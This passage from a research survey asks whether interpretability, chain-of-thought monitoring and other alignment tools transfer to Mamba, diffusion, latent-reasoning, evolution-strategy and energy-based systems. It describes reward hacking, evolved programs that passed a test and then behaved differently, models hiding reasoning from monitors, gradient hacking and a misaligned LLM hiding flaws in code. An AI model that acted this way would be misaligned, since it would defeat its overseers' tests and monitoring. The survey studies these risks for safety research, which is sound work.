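Patching works only if researchers can rerun the same computation with a single change. With a very random system, they would have to average over many runs. Patching doesn't require gradients, but they greatly reduce the number of runs. A model with 48 layers has 1,128 pairs of layers, and testing the connection between each pair takes a separate run. With gradients, researchers can estimate the effects of all these connections together in about five to ten passes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that the usual procedure assumes a model performs a task in only one way, and returns a single circuit even if there are several.

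### From image networks to language models

Some of these tools are older than LLMs. According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), the tuned lens was partly inspired by a 2016 finding that linear probes could read predictions from the middle layers of image classifiers. Early circuit research also used image networks, and it produced the *universality hypothesis* that different networks develop similar features and circuits. Researchers easily applied probes to language models. Individual neurons were harder to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

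### Tools that carried over unchanged

Mamba and RWKV are language models that read text in order and carry forward a fixed-size memory instead of using ordinary attention. Paulo and colleagues steered Mamba and BTLM, a transformer of about the same size, towards and away from seven behaviours. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Steering had very little effect on sycophancy in either model.

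Their test of probes is closer to what alignment researchers need. They trained both models to answer questions truthfully if the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly if it contained Bob. Then they trained probes on easy Alice questions and checked whether the probes could identify the correct answer to hard Bob questions. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard type of probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. The method's weaknesses carried over too, since the probes did little better than guessing in both models on two kinds of arithmetic, modular addition and squaring.

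The tuned lens also worked on Mamba, though in the earliest layers it mostly returned the input word, because Mamba uses the same table of numbers for input and output words.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba model, feature by feature, with Pythia, a transformer of similar size. It matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most with it across a million tokens (words or parts of words). The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 between two Pythia models that started from different random weights, and only 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. So changing the architecture made very little difference. The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single punctuation mark, while most complex features scored between 0.3 and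 0.8.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) reports even closer agreement, with 99.98% of Mamba's features near the top of the alignment scale. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model don't fully agree, so a figure this high may mean that the measure is too lenient.

These successes are encouraging, but the change from Pythia to Mamba is small. It replaces only the transformer, one of the paradigm's seven layers. Both models have a residual stream, and both learned by backpropagation to predict the next word of the same collection of text.

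### Tools that needed rebuilding

In a transformer, researchers can cut the link between two words and see whether the answer gets worse. Mamba has no such links, because it blends neighbouring words and then adds them to its memory. Sharma and colleagues could not cleanly remove one word's contribution to another, and could only block a word's influence on everything after it. The results suggested that facts move through Mamba much as they do through transformers, but this version of the method was too imprecise to isolate the role of the prompt's last word.

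They also had to find a new place to edit facts in Mamba. The editing method changes one grid of weights so that the model, for example, names England instead of France as the country Emmanuel Macron leads. In transformers, that grid belongs to a component Mamba doesn't have. They tested three alternatives at every layer on 2,000 facts, and editing the grid that produces each block's output worked best. The method uses gradient descent to calculate the change, so it wouldn't work on a system without gradients.

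Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used a version of the John and Mary task with three names. They mapped the components involved in Mamba and adapted an automatic search to treat each word position separately. Several tests pointed to layer 39 of 48 as a bottleneck. When they subtracted the average activation for one name at that layer and added the average for another, the model switched to the intended name more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that they had found part of the real mechanism.

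Diffusion language models are a bigger departure, because they don't write from left to right. They start with hidden or random words and refine many positions at once over a series of steps. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted sparse autoencoders to two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to decide whether to train the autoencoders on still-hidden words or visible ones, and whether to steer all positions at every step or only the unfinished ones.

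The rebuilt tools worked well. In the deepest layer tested, steering Dream scored 0.38 on a scale that combines the intended change with fluency, while steering Qwen, an ordinary language model, scored −0.02. Qwen did better in one middle layer, by 0.14 to 0.11. Part of Dream's advantage may come from the researchers steering it at each of 30 steps.

### Findings that did not repeat

A tool can carry over to a new architecture even when the discoveries made with it do not. Earlier work on transformers found that 1–5% of neurons had close counterparts in a copy of the model trained from different random weights. Wang and colleagues found almost no such neurons when they compared Pythia with Mamba, although the features that autoencoders extracted from the two models matched well.

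Only some findings about how transformers recall facts also held in Mamba. In transformers, one kind of component matters at the end of the subject's name ("Michael Jordan") but not at the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues found no component in Mamba with this pattern. But a simple linear formula could retrieve more than half the facts for 10 of 26 kinds of relation in Mamba, close to the 11 in the transformer Pythia.

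Another example is *induction*, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. Transformers and Mamba both do this by storing information about A together with B, but Mamba stores it one position late, at the word after B. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same one-position delay with names. Neither team knows why. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that in small diffusion models, the induction circuit also copies from later text. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that even retraining an existing model can alter its circuits, as happened in ordinary language models converted into diffusion models.

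Sharma and colleagues had speculated that models recall facts at the end of a subject's name because they read from left to right and cannot recognise the subject any earlier. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early peak of activity at the subject in Dream and LLaDA, even though both process the whole text at once. Reading order is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

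If the architecture changed, a monitor built around a known circuit would need new research, but one that learns what to detect from labelled examples, as a probe does, might only need retraining.

### Why chain-of-thought monitoring works

A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. It needs no access to activations, but it works only if the model does the important part of its reasoning in words that people understand. Monitoring is therefore the technique that depends most on today's LLMs.

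*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, gives two reasons why current models often meet this condition. The first is that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to go through the text. While a transformer works on one word, information moves only upwards through its layers, so a model with 50 layers can pass a result through at most 50 of them before it has to write something down and start again at the bottom. Models also mostly use words in their ordinary sense, because they were pretrained on human writing.

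The other reason is that models often write down, out of habit, reasoning they could have done silently, including remarks such as "Let's hack". A monitor can catch these remarks, but their absence is weak evidence of safety, because a model could do the incriminating reasoning in its activations and write down only the harmless part.

The paper mainly warns that developers could accidentally lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. More reinforcement learning on final results could make the reasoning drift away from readable English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good could teach a model to hide what it is doing, and rewarding only the final answer for looking good could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both. New architectures could also reason without words. Only this last danger involves a new architecture, so monitoring could fail even if transformers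 stay in use. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitoring works on each model, publish the results and consider them when choosing a design.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses part of the condition mathematically. If X is the prompt, Z the written reasoning and O the output, the conditional mutual information I(Z; O | X) must be greater than zero. This means that someone who knows the prompt must be able to learn more about the output by reading the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs" if developers want to base a safety argument on monitoring. As a fallback, it proposes training another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text.

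### Models that reason in hidden states

Some experimental models already reason without words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two examples, Coconut and CODI. At each reasoning step, the model feeds its last layer's activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, then answers in ordinary text. This uses less compute because a few such steps can replace a long written chain.

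Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured what monitors lose when a model's reasoning is hidden. They tested versions of a language model with one billion weights on school mathematics. The version that wrote out its reasoning got 62% of answers right, CODI, which hides its reasoning, got 56%, and a version with no reasoning steps got 26%. Hidden reasoning thus kept about four-fifths of the accuracy gained from written reasoning.

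They then trained the models to exploit hints such as "I think the answer is 1020". A monitor had to detect when a hint had changed the answer. The most reliable monitor across tasks and models was a probe on the activations at the answer, which worked whether the reasoning was written or hidden. In mathematics, reading the written steps could work as well, because the steps often failed to lead to the answer given. On common-sense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer, the written reasoning was less useful.

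This result is encouraging for probes, but they don't fully replace a readable chain of thought. To train the probe, the researchers needed examples labelled for this one behaviour, which they got by asking every question with and without the hint. Someone reading a chain of thought, by contrast, can notice misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. The probe also performed worse on a different set of common-sense questions.

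A translation of hidden reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Coconut's developers had suggested that it solves logic puzzles by searching a tree of possibilities, and the probabilities they measured fit that description. But *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that Coconut could solve those puzzles without its hidden steps. On mathematics, the hidden steps did contain real intermediate results, which a method like the logit lens could display. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also warns that Coconut's hidden steps may not correspond to faithful reasoning. Before trusting a translation, researchers need to change the hidden steps and see whether the answer changes.

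The largest test so far involves DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's diffusion version of its Gemma 4 model. Between refinement steps, it passes on a draft of the text and, for each position, a vector that people can't read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation that never passes through something people can interpret. It is up to 28.6 times Gemma 4's if people can't interpret the vectors, but only 1.1 times if they can.

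To find out which figure applies, the researchers used the logit lens to reduce each vector to its eight most probable words and discarded the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only words with a probability of at least 3% worked too, and most of those words were guesses at the final text or close to it. Monitors also did about as well on DiffusionGemma's output as on Gemma's.

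But the order of reasoning was harder to follow, because later words can influence earlier ones and the model can revise a word between steps. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the design, which pushes the vectors towards the representations of actual words. A future model without that feature, or with much more reinforcement learning, could be far more opaque.

### Will sparse, shared representations make interpretability general?

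Some alignment researchers expect interpretability to carry over to almost any capable learner. A general system needs only a small part of what it knows for any one task, so only a few of its components should be active at a time, and people can study those. These researchers also expect different learners to develop similar representations, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. If so, they could translate an unfamiliar system's activations into a language model's and use their existing tools.

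The sparsity claim is plausible for knowledge, but less so for the components that store it. A system could use few facts at once and still spread each fact over all its components, much like the network trained to copy the Picbreeder skull. Finding features that people can name is not enough evidence either. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a study in which automated interpretability scores did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

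The best evidence for shared representations comes from comparing Mamba with Pythia, but those models were trained on the same text. Text and image models seem to share only broad categories, which may be too coarse for safety work. For example, a translator might show that a system is processing something about money, but not that it is planning to hide a loss.

A fair test would need a capable system that had learned from different data or by a different method. The optimistic argument would be seriously weakened if replacing the system's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction ruined its performance, if a good reconstruction needed thousands of features at once, or if the system's features matched a language model's no better than an untrained network's do. Lower agreement on complex features would not be enough, because Wang and colleagues also found that between two copies of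 Pythia. Researchers could also train the new system to deceive in a known way and check whether the translator reveals it. Until someone runs such tests, we have good reason to expect transfer to other neural networks trained on text, but much weaker reason to expect it beyond them.

### What each technique requires

Each column in the table is a property of a system, and a technique can be used on a new kind of system that has every property the technique needs. Every technique requires people to be able to run the system, so the table leaves that out. "Helps" means the technique can work without the property, but less well, more slowly or with some redesign. A technique whose requirements are met can still give misleading results, as the personality tests did.

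| Technique | Can be trained towards a target | Readable internal states | Can change a state and rerun | Stable units | Gradients | Human language | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluations | No | No | No | No | No | Helps | Similar behaviour in tests and in use |
| Restriction and monitoring (AI control) | No | No | No | No | No | Helps | A system that people can contain |
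| Training from human feedback | Yes | No | No | No | Helps | No | Behaviour that people can judge |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No | No | Helps | No | An expert to observe |
| Impact penalties | Yes | No | No | No | Helps | No | A measure of side effects |
| Character training | Yes | No | No | No | Helps | Yes | Knowledge of human concepts |
| Deliberately flawed models | Yes | No | No | No | Helps | No | A separate way to measure the flaw |
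| Linear probes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Labelled examples |
| Logit lens and tuned lens | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Helps | Layers that add to a running total |
| Steering | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Examples of a behaviour and its opposite |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Yes | Helps | Yes | No | No | Activations that behave like sums |
| Circuit analysis | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helps | No | Little randomness, or many repeated runs |
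| Fact editing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weights that people can edit |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Important reasoning that passes through the text |

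## Evolutionary methods

"Evolution" can refer to at least three ways of building AI, and each gives researchers something different to examine. *Evolution strategies* adjust the weights of a neural network, so the result is a single network. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolve program code, which a programmer can read. In *open-ended evolution*, agents copy themselves with random changes and compete for resources, so the result is a population that keeps changing.

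### How evolution strategies work

One round of training has four steps.

1. Make N copies of the model and add random noise to every weight. Copy i gets the noise σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, that average 0 and typically lie between −1 and 1. The number σ sets the size of the perturbation.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score, Rᵢ.
3. Multiply each εᵢ by its copy's score, average the results over all the copies, and divide by σ:

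g = (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N) / (Nσ).

4. Move the original model's weights a small step in the direction g, and throw the copies away.

The list g is an estimate of the gradient, the slopes that backpropagation would calculate exactly. Getting it requires only running the model.

Suppose a model has two weights, A and B, and a score of 5. The score rises by 3 for each unit added to A and doesn't depend on B. With σ = 0.1 and four copies, a round might go like this.

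| Copy | ε for A | ε for B | Score | Score × ε for A | Score × ε for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 4.7 | −4.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | −2.65 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 4.7 | −4.7 | −2.35 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

Dividing the last two averages by 0.1 gives estimated slopes of 3 for A, which is exactly right, and 0.75 for B, which should be 0. The estimate for B is too high because the copy with the most added to B also happened to have a high value of A. More copies would bring the estimate for B closer to 0.

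### Why billions of weights seemed hopeless

In a large model, almost all the movement is like the movement of B. If only one direction improves the score, the irrelevant movement is about √((d − 1)/N) times as large as the useful movement, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) put this ratio at about 15,000 to 1 for a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. Qiu, Gan and colleagues note in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) that earlier researchers had used 10,000 copies or more for networks with a few million weights at most. *Hyper-ES* (2026) still argues that the plain method is ineffective and unstable for LLMs, because nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the useful one.

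Hardware was another obstacle. If every input goes to a differently perturbed copy of the network, a GPU uses each weight it fetches only once and spends most of its time waiting for memory, much as CPUs did with early neural networks.

### The experiments that changed this

Qiu and colleagues tested their method on seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per round. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Their method raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more probable. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with their method but never exceeded 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

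Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown test on two of the same models and got a different ranking.

| Model | Evolution strategies, 2025 test | GRPO, 2025 test | Evolution strategies, 2026 test | GRPO, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

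GRPO did far better in the second test than in the first, so the original advantage of evolution strategies probably came largely from weak GRPO runs. Across four tasks and both models, GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. But *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found evolution strategies ahead by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four of its tasks, using a model with 4 billion weights. At these model sizes the two methods seem about equally good, and the ranking depends on how carefully each is tuned.

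*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the hardware obstacle using a method called EGGROLL. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the ordinary method draws 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL can draw one random column and one random row (8,192 numbers) and multiply them to fill the grid. The GPU can then multiply the original grid by all the inputs at once and add a small correction for each copy. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights and large populations.

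Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a model with 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its score rose from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. GRPO needed too much memory to run in this set-up. The model was an RWKV, whose small fixed-size memory leaves room on the GPUs for more copies of the model. On transformers, EGGROLL only about matched GRPO.

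Later work has mostly made the method more efficient. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) halved the number of runs needed for each random direction. Given the same time, this produced better results in eleven of fourteen settings and significantly worse results in none. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to problems of suitable difficulty and averaged 73.5% on school mathematics, against 73.3% for GRPO and 72.1% for plain evolution strategies. Their method also took less time and memory than a memory-saving version of GRPO.

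### Why 30 copies can be enough

Dailey and colleagues found that, after a while in these training runs, all 30 copies scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. Near a good set of weights, a large random change does damage in almost any direction. The changes are all nearly the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of damage, and the remaining differences in score show which directions are better. Averaging keeps the useful part and cancels much of the noise. On a model with 7 billion weights, the improvement per round levelled off at about 30 copies, because the remaining noise hardly affected performance.

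This tolerance for noise seems to come from pretraining. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made thousands of random variants of a pretrained model, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies without further training, on models with up to 8 billion weights, although some of the gain came from better formatting. The share of random changes that helped grew with model size. Good solutions were too rare around untrained networks to find by guessing.

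So the successes with fine-tuning depend on earlier training by backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, with six layers and whole-number weights, using up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per round. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better), but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer was also a weak baseline, because they trained it with plain gradient descent instead of the refined version that developers normally use. Evolution strategies can already replace reinforcement learning at the end of training, but replacing backpropagation altogether would take far more computation.

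### What survives in a network trained this way

Researchers can still read the activations of an LLM fine-tuned by evolution strategies, train probes on them, and overwrite a state and rerun the model. They can also calculate gradients, because backpropagation works on an ordinary network regardless of how it was trained. The small whole-number model has no useful gradients because of its rounding and clipping. Researchers could still patch its activations one at a time, but this is slower than using gradients.

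Training from human feedback also works with evolution strategies, which can maximise a reward model's score as easily as any other. They can also reward properties that depend on more than one response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them to train models on the relation between an answer and a separate statement about whether the model knows the answer. A developer could also score a model on whether it behaves the same way in tests and in normal use. Reinforcement learning could use such a score too, by giving both responses the same reward.

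Evolution strategies make it harder to work out what fine-tuning has changed. Hoy and colleagues found that GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost untouched, while evolution strategies left only 2–4% almost untouched and moved the weights roughly 90 to 100 times as far. Comparing the weights before and after evolution strategies would therefore show mostly noise. But when they mixed the weights of the two trained models in different proportions, the mixtures worked about as well as the two models themselves. The models are therefore probably similar enough inside for probes trained on one to work on the other, which would be easy to test.

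This movement can also damage what a model learned earlier. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the new task levelled off after about 200 rounds, but accuracy on an older test kept falling, eventually by about 10%. Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. When they used GRPO instead, the score rose to 78.3%. A model learns to refuse harmful requests before this training, so it could lose that ability too.

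*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a reason to expect less damage. If safe behaviour depends on a small number of directions in weight space, random changes should rarely affect it. Ordinary fine-tuning does more harm than this predicts because its changes aren't random. Evolution strategies move the weights mostly at random, so they should do less harm per unit of distance, but they also move the weights much farther. Counting how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after training would show which effect is larger.

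### Evolved programs

AlphaEvolve starts with a program containing a block of code marked as open to change. A language model generates a new version of the block, a fixed checker runs the program and returns a score, and high-scoring versions become the starting points for further changes. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) illustrates this with a geometry problem. The evolving code generates a set of centres, and the checker rejects malformed answers and calculates the radius the centres allow. Because selection depends on the checker's score, the method suits problems where a computer can evaluate the result.

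*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster LLM training among AlphaEvolve's uses. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that mathematicians also tried it on 67 problems, where it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several.

An evolved program has no activations to probe, but people can read it, run it on unusual inputs and sometimes prove that it is correct. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a related experiment, which improved a language model's score by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. Where the scoring had a loophole, the rewritten instructions described in plain language how to exploit it. Deleting those lines made the model behave better and kept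 the legitimate improvements.

Evolved code may be harder to read than instructions in English. The checker rewards only results, so useless lines, unexplained constants and overlapping fixes can build up over thousands of versions. A programmer can still test what happens when a line is removed, and a language model can rewrite the program more clearly and check that it gives the same outputs. But neither helps much if the program's important decisions come from a neural network that it calls, because researchers then still have to probe the network.

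AlphaEvolve also depends on an LLM to propose the changes. A misaligned LLM would have many chances to insert a hidden flaw, and a checker that measured only speed or accuracy might not detect it. Developers could monitor the model's chain of thought, as they can with any coding agent. This kind of code evolution therefore adds to deep learning more than it replaces it.

### Evolving populations

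Open-ended evolution is the hardest of the three to oversee, because a population has no single set of weights to inspect. If one agent in a thousand has a dangerous trait, testing 100 agents at random will miss it 90% of the time. If agents with the trait reproduce 10% faster than the others, they will make up half the population after about 73 generations, and earlier safety tests will no longer describe it accurately.

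A population can also adapt to the tests used on it. The best example is in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers in artificial evolution. Charles Ofria studied small self-copying programs that could reproduce faster by performing certain tasks. To keep reproduction rates constant, he had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent.

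The rates stayed level for a time, then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment. The programs that spread next performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could reproduce quickly afterwards.

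These programs were far too simple to intend to deceive anyone. Deleting those that failed the test was enough to fill the population with programs that passed it and then behaved differently. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring reproduction continuously in the normal environment and removing any program that reproduced faster than its ancestors. This suggests that populations of more capable agents are better controlled by constant monitoring and limits on copying than by a single test before release.

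Evolutionary methods have no direct equivalent of feedback training unless people choose which agents reproduce. Picbreeder's users chose which pictures reproduced, which gave them some control over the results without a formula for what they wanted. People could not do this for millions of agents whose behaviour takes hours to judge, though language models might do some of the choosing.

### Reward hacking under selection

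Lehman and colleagues' collection includes many cases of reward hacking, some from long before LLMs. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The winners were tall, rigid bodies that fell over. GenProg, a program that repairs software by mutating it, had to fix a faulty sorting program. One of its solutions always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted because nothing in it was out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One mutant deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to every program in the population.

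Selection can also produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous. The best of the networks controlling them had almost no connections, and most ignored nearly everything their sensors detected. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could get a perfect score by eating every other item. The researchers could tell from the networks' structure that something was wrong, despite their excellent scores.

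The collection shows that reward hacking doesn't require gradient descent. It can't show how common reward hacking is, because people submitted stories that were surprising, and the editors chose 32 of the 90 submissions. AlphaEvolve's users have had similar trouble with unwanted behaviour. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the choice of checker strongly affected the quality of the results, and that finding new results depended on designing the checker to prevent such behaviour.

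Qiu and colleagues offer the main evidence that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They trained a model to give short answers, and scored each answer only on how close its length was to that of the shortest correct one. When trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model sometimes produced a few nonsensical symbols of about the right length. A strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this. Evolution strategies reached similar scores without a penalty, and the answers stayed sensible.

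The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies reward a whole neighbourhood of models. If a trick works only with very precise weights, most of the perturbed copies will fail at it, and the average reward will favour a sturdier solution. GRPO, by contrast, can reinforce a trick that appears in a single sampled answer.

This would help only against fragile tricks. A tall creature still falls over if its proportions change slightly, so perturbing it would not have prevented the problem in Sims's experiment. The evidence also comes from one model and one artificial task, with four runs per setting. A different kind of evolutionary search showed no general advantage. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared methods of finding loopholes in regulations. Evolving a language model's prompts found 53% of the loopholes in historical regulations and 59% of those in fictional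 ones, while reinforcement learning found 61% and 52%.

### Arguments that assume gradient descent

Many alignment arguments mention gradient descent but apply to any process that selects for high scores. One is the worry that training could produce a system with its own goal that happens to match the intended goal during training. The usual example is biological evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. This worry applies to all three kinds of evolution.

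The idea of *gradient hacking* depends more on the training method. A model that understood its own training might arrange its internal computation so that the gradients never pointed towards changing its goals. Evolution strategies don't calculate gradients this way, so the model would instead have to ensure that randomly altered copies of itself scored worse whenever their goals changed.

How much this method differs from gradient descent depends on the size of the perturbations, σ. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the average update approaches the true gradient as the number of weights, d, grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, while Dailey and colleagues used a σ of 0.001, more than 80 times as large. The proof describes a trend, not an exact limit for a given model. Still, updates in practice reflect a fairly wide neighbourhood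 around the current weights, so a defence that relied on the exact gradient at one point would probably fail.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so a model could in theory avoid being changed by never trying the behaviour that developers want. Evolution strategies test copies of the model whose weights have already been altered, which gives the model less control over what the copies do. Qiu and colleagues' results for their smallest model are consistent with this. Evolution strategies taught it a task that it almost never got right at the start, and on which reinforcement learning had made no progress. For the same reason, evolution strategies could help evaluators bring out abilities that a model was hiding.

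Some practical safeguards also use gradients directly. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of a model's weight changes shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. They delayed the hacking by confining the gradients to directions taken from a clean run. The random movement in evolution strategies would probably hide this warning sign. Developers could still confine each update to the same directions, which would also remove most of the noise.

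## Energy-based models

Replacing language models with energy-based models would change how an AI arrives at its answers, but would probably keep neural networks, backpropagation and GPUs. Advocates claim it would make AI much safer because developers could add rules to a finished system without retraining it. The main drawback could be the loss of reasoning that people can read.

### How an energy becomes an answer

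An energy-based model gives each candidate answer y to a question x an energy E(x, y), which is lower the better the answer fits. The usual formula for turning energies into probabilities is

p(y|x) = e^(−E(x, y)/T) / Z(x).

T is the temperature, which controls how much more probable low-energy answers are than high-energy ones. Z(x), the normalising sum, is the total of e^(−E(x, y)/T) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "She filled the kettle and put it on the" had only three possible endings.

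| Ending | Energy | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 1 | 70.5% | 87.9% |
| shelf | 2 | 25.9% | 11.9% |
| moon | 4 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

To give a single answer, the model only has to find the answer with the lowest energy. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that this doesn't require the normalising sum, which is the same for every answer to a given question. With three endings, a program can score them all. If the answer is a list of continuous numbers, such as the angles of a robot's joints, the program can start with a random list and improve it by gradient descent, which here changes the answer and not the weights. The search can get stuck at an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best, so the result may depend on where it started.

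### Why training is hard

Training has to lower the energy of correct answers relative to other answers, because lowering every answer's energy by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. This requires taking into account the normalising sum, which is usually far too long to calculate. With a vocabulary of 32,768 words, there are about 10^90 possible 20-word answers. An LLM avoids this problem by choosing one word at a time, so each sum has only 32,768 terms.

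Dai and Du describe several ways round the sum, and researchers have added another that trains the search itself.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Lower the energy of real examples and raise the energy of answers the model currently favours | Finding those answers takes a long random search at every training step |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | Train the network to tell real examples from fake ones | Fakes that are easy to spot teach it little |
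| Score matching | Fit the slopes of the energy, which don't depend on the normalising sum | The slopes are unreliable where examples are scarce |
| Training through the search | Run a few steps of the search, then adjust the weights so that it ends closer to the correct answer | Backpropagation has to calculate slopes of slopes |

Hinton and Sejnowski developed Boltzmann machines in the 1980s. These learned by sampling, which is partly why training them was so much slower than backpropagation. Score matching later became the basis of many diffusion models, which now generate images and some text.

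### Results on language and puzzles

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer by backpropagating through its own search. To predict each word, the model starts with random probabilities, calculates their energy, and adjusts them over several steps of gradient descent to lower it.

They compared it with a standard transformer by measuring how fast errors fell as they scaled up training. The energy-based model improved up to 35% faster. For text, the advantage was over 30% only when they added data or used larger batches of examples, and it was slight when they added weights or computation. Computation is probably the fairest basis for comparison, because the energy-based model uses more of it on each word.

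In the same study, extra search steps and extra attempts improved text prediction by up to 29%, while the standard transformer gained nothing from additional passes. But LLMs normally use extra computation to write a chain of thought, and these models were too small to benefit from one, so the experiment didn't compare the search with its main alternative.

Badly chosen step sizes often made training unstable, and the method struggled when a question had many different good answers. Gladstone and colleagues expect the advantage to grow at the scale of leading LLMs, but their largest model had 800 million weights, so they are extrapolating about a thousandfold in both data and model size.

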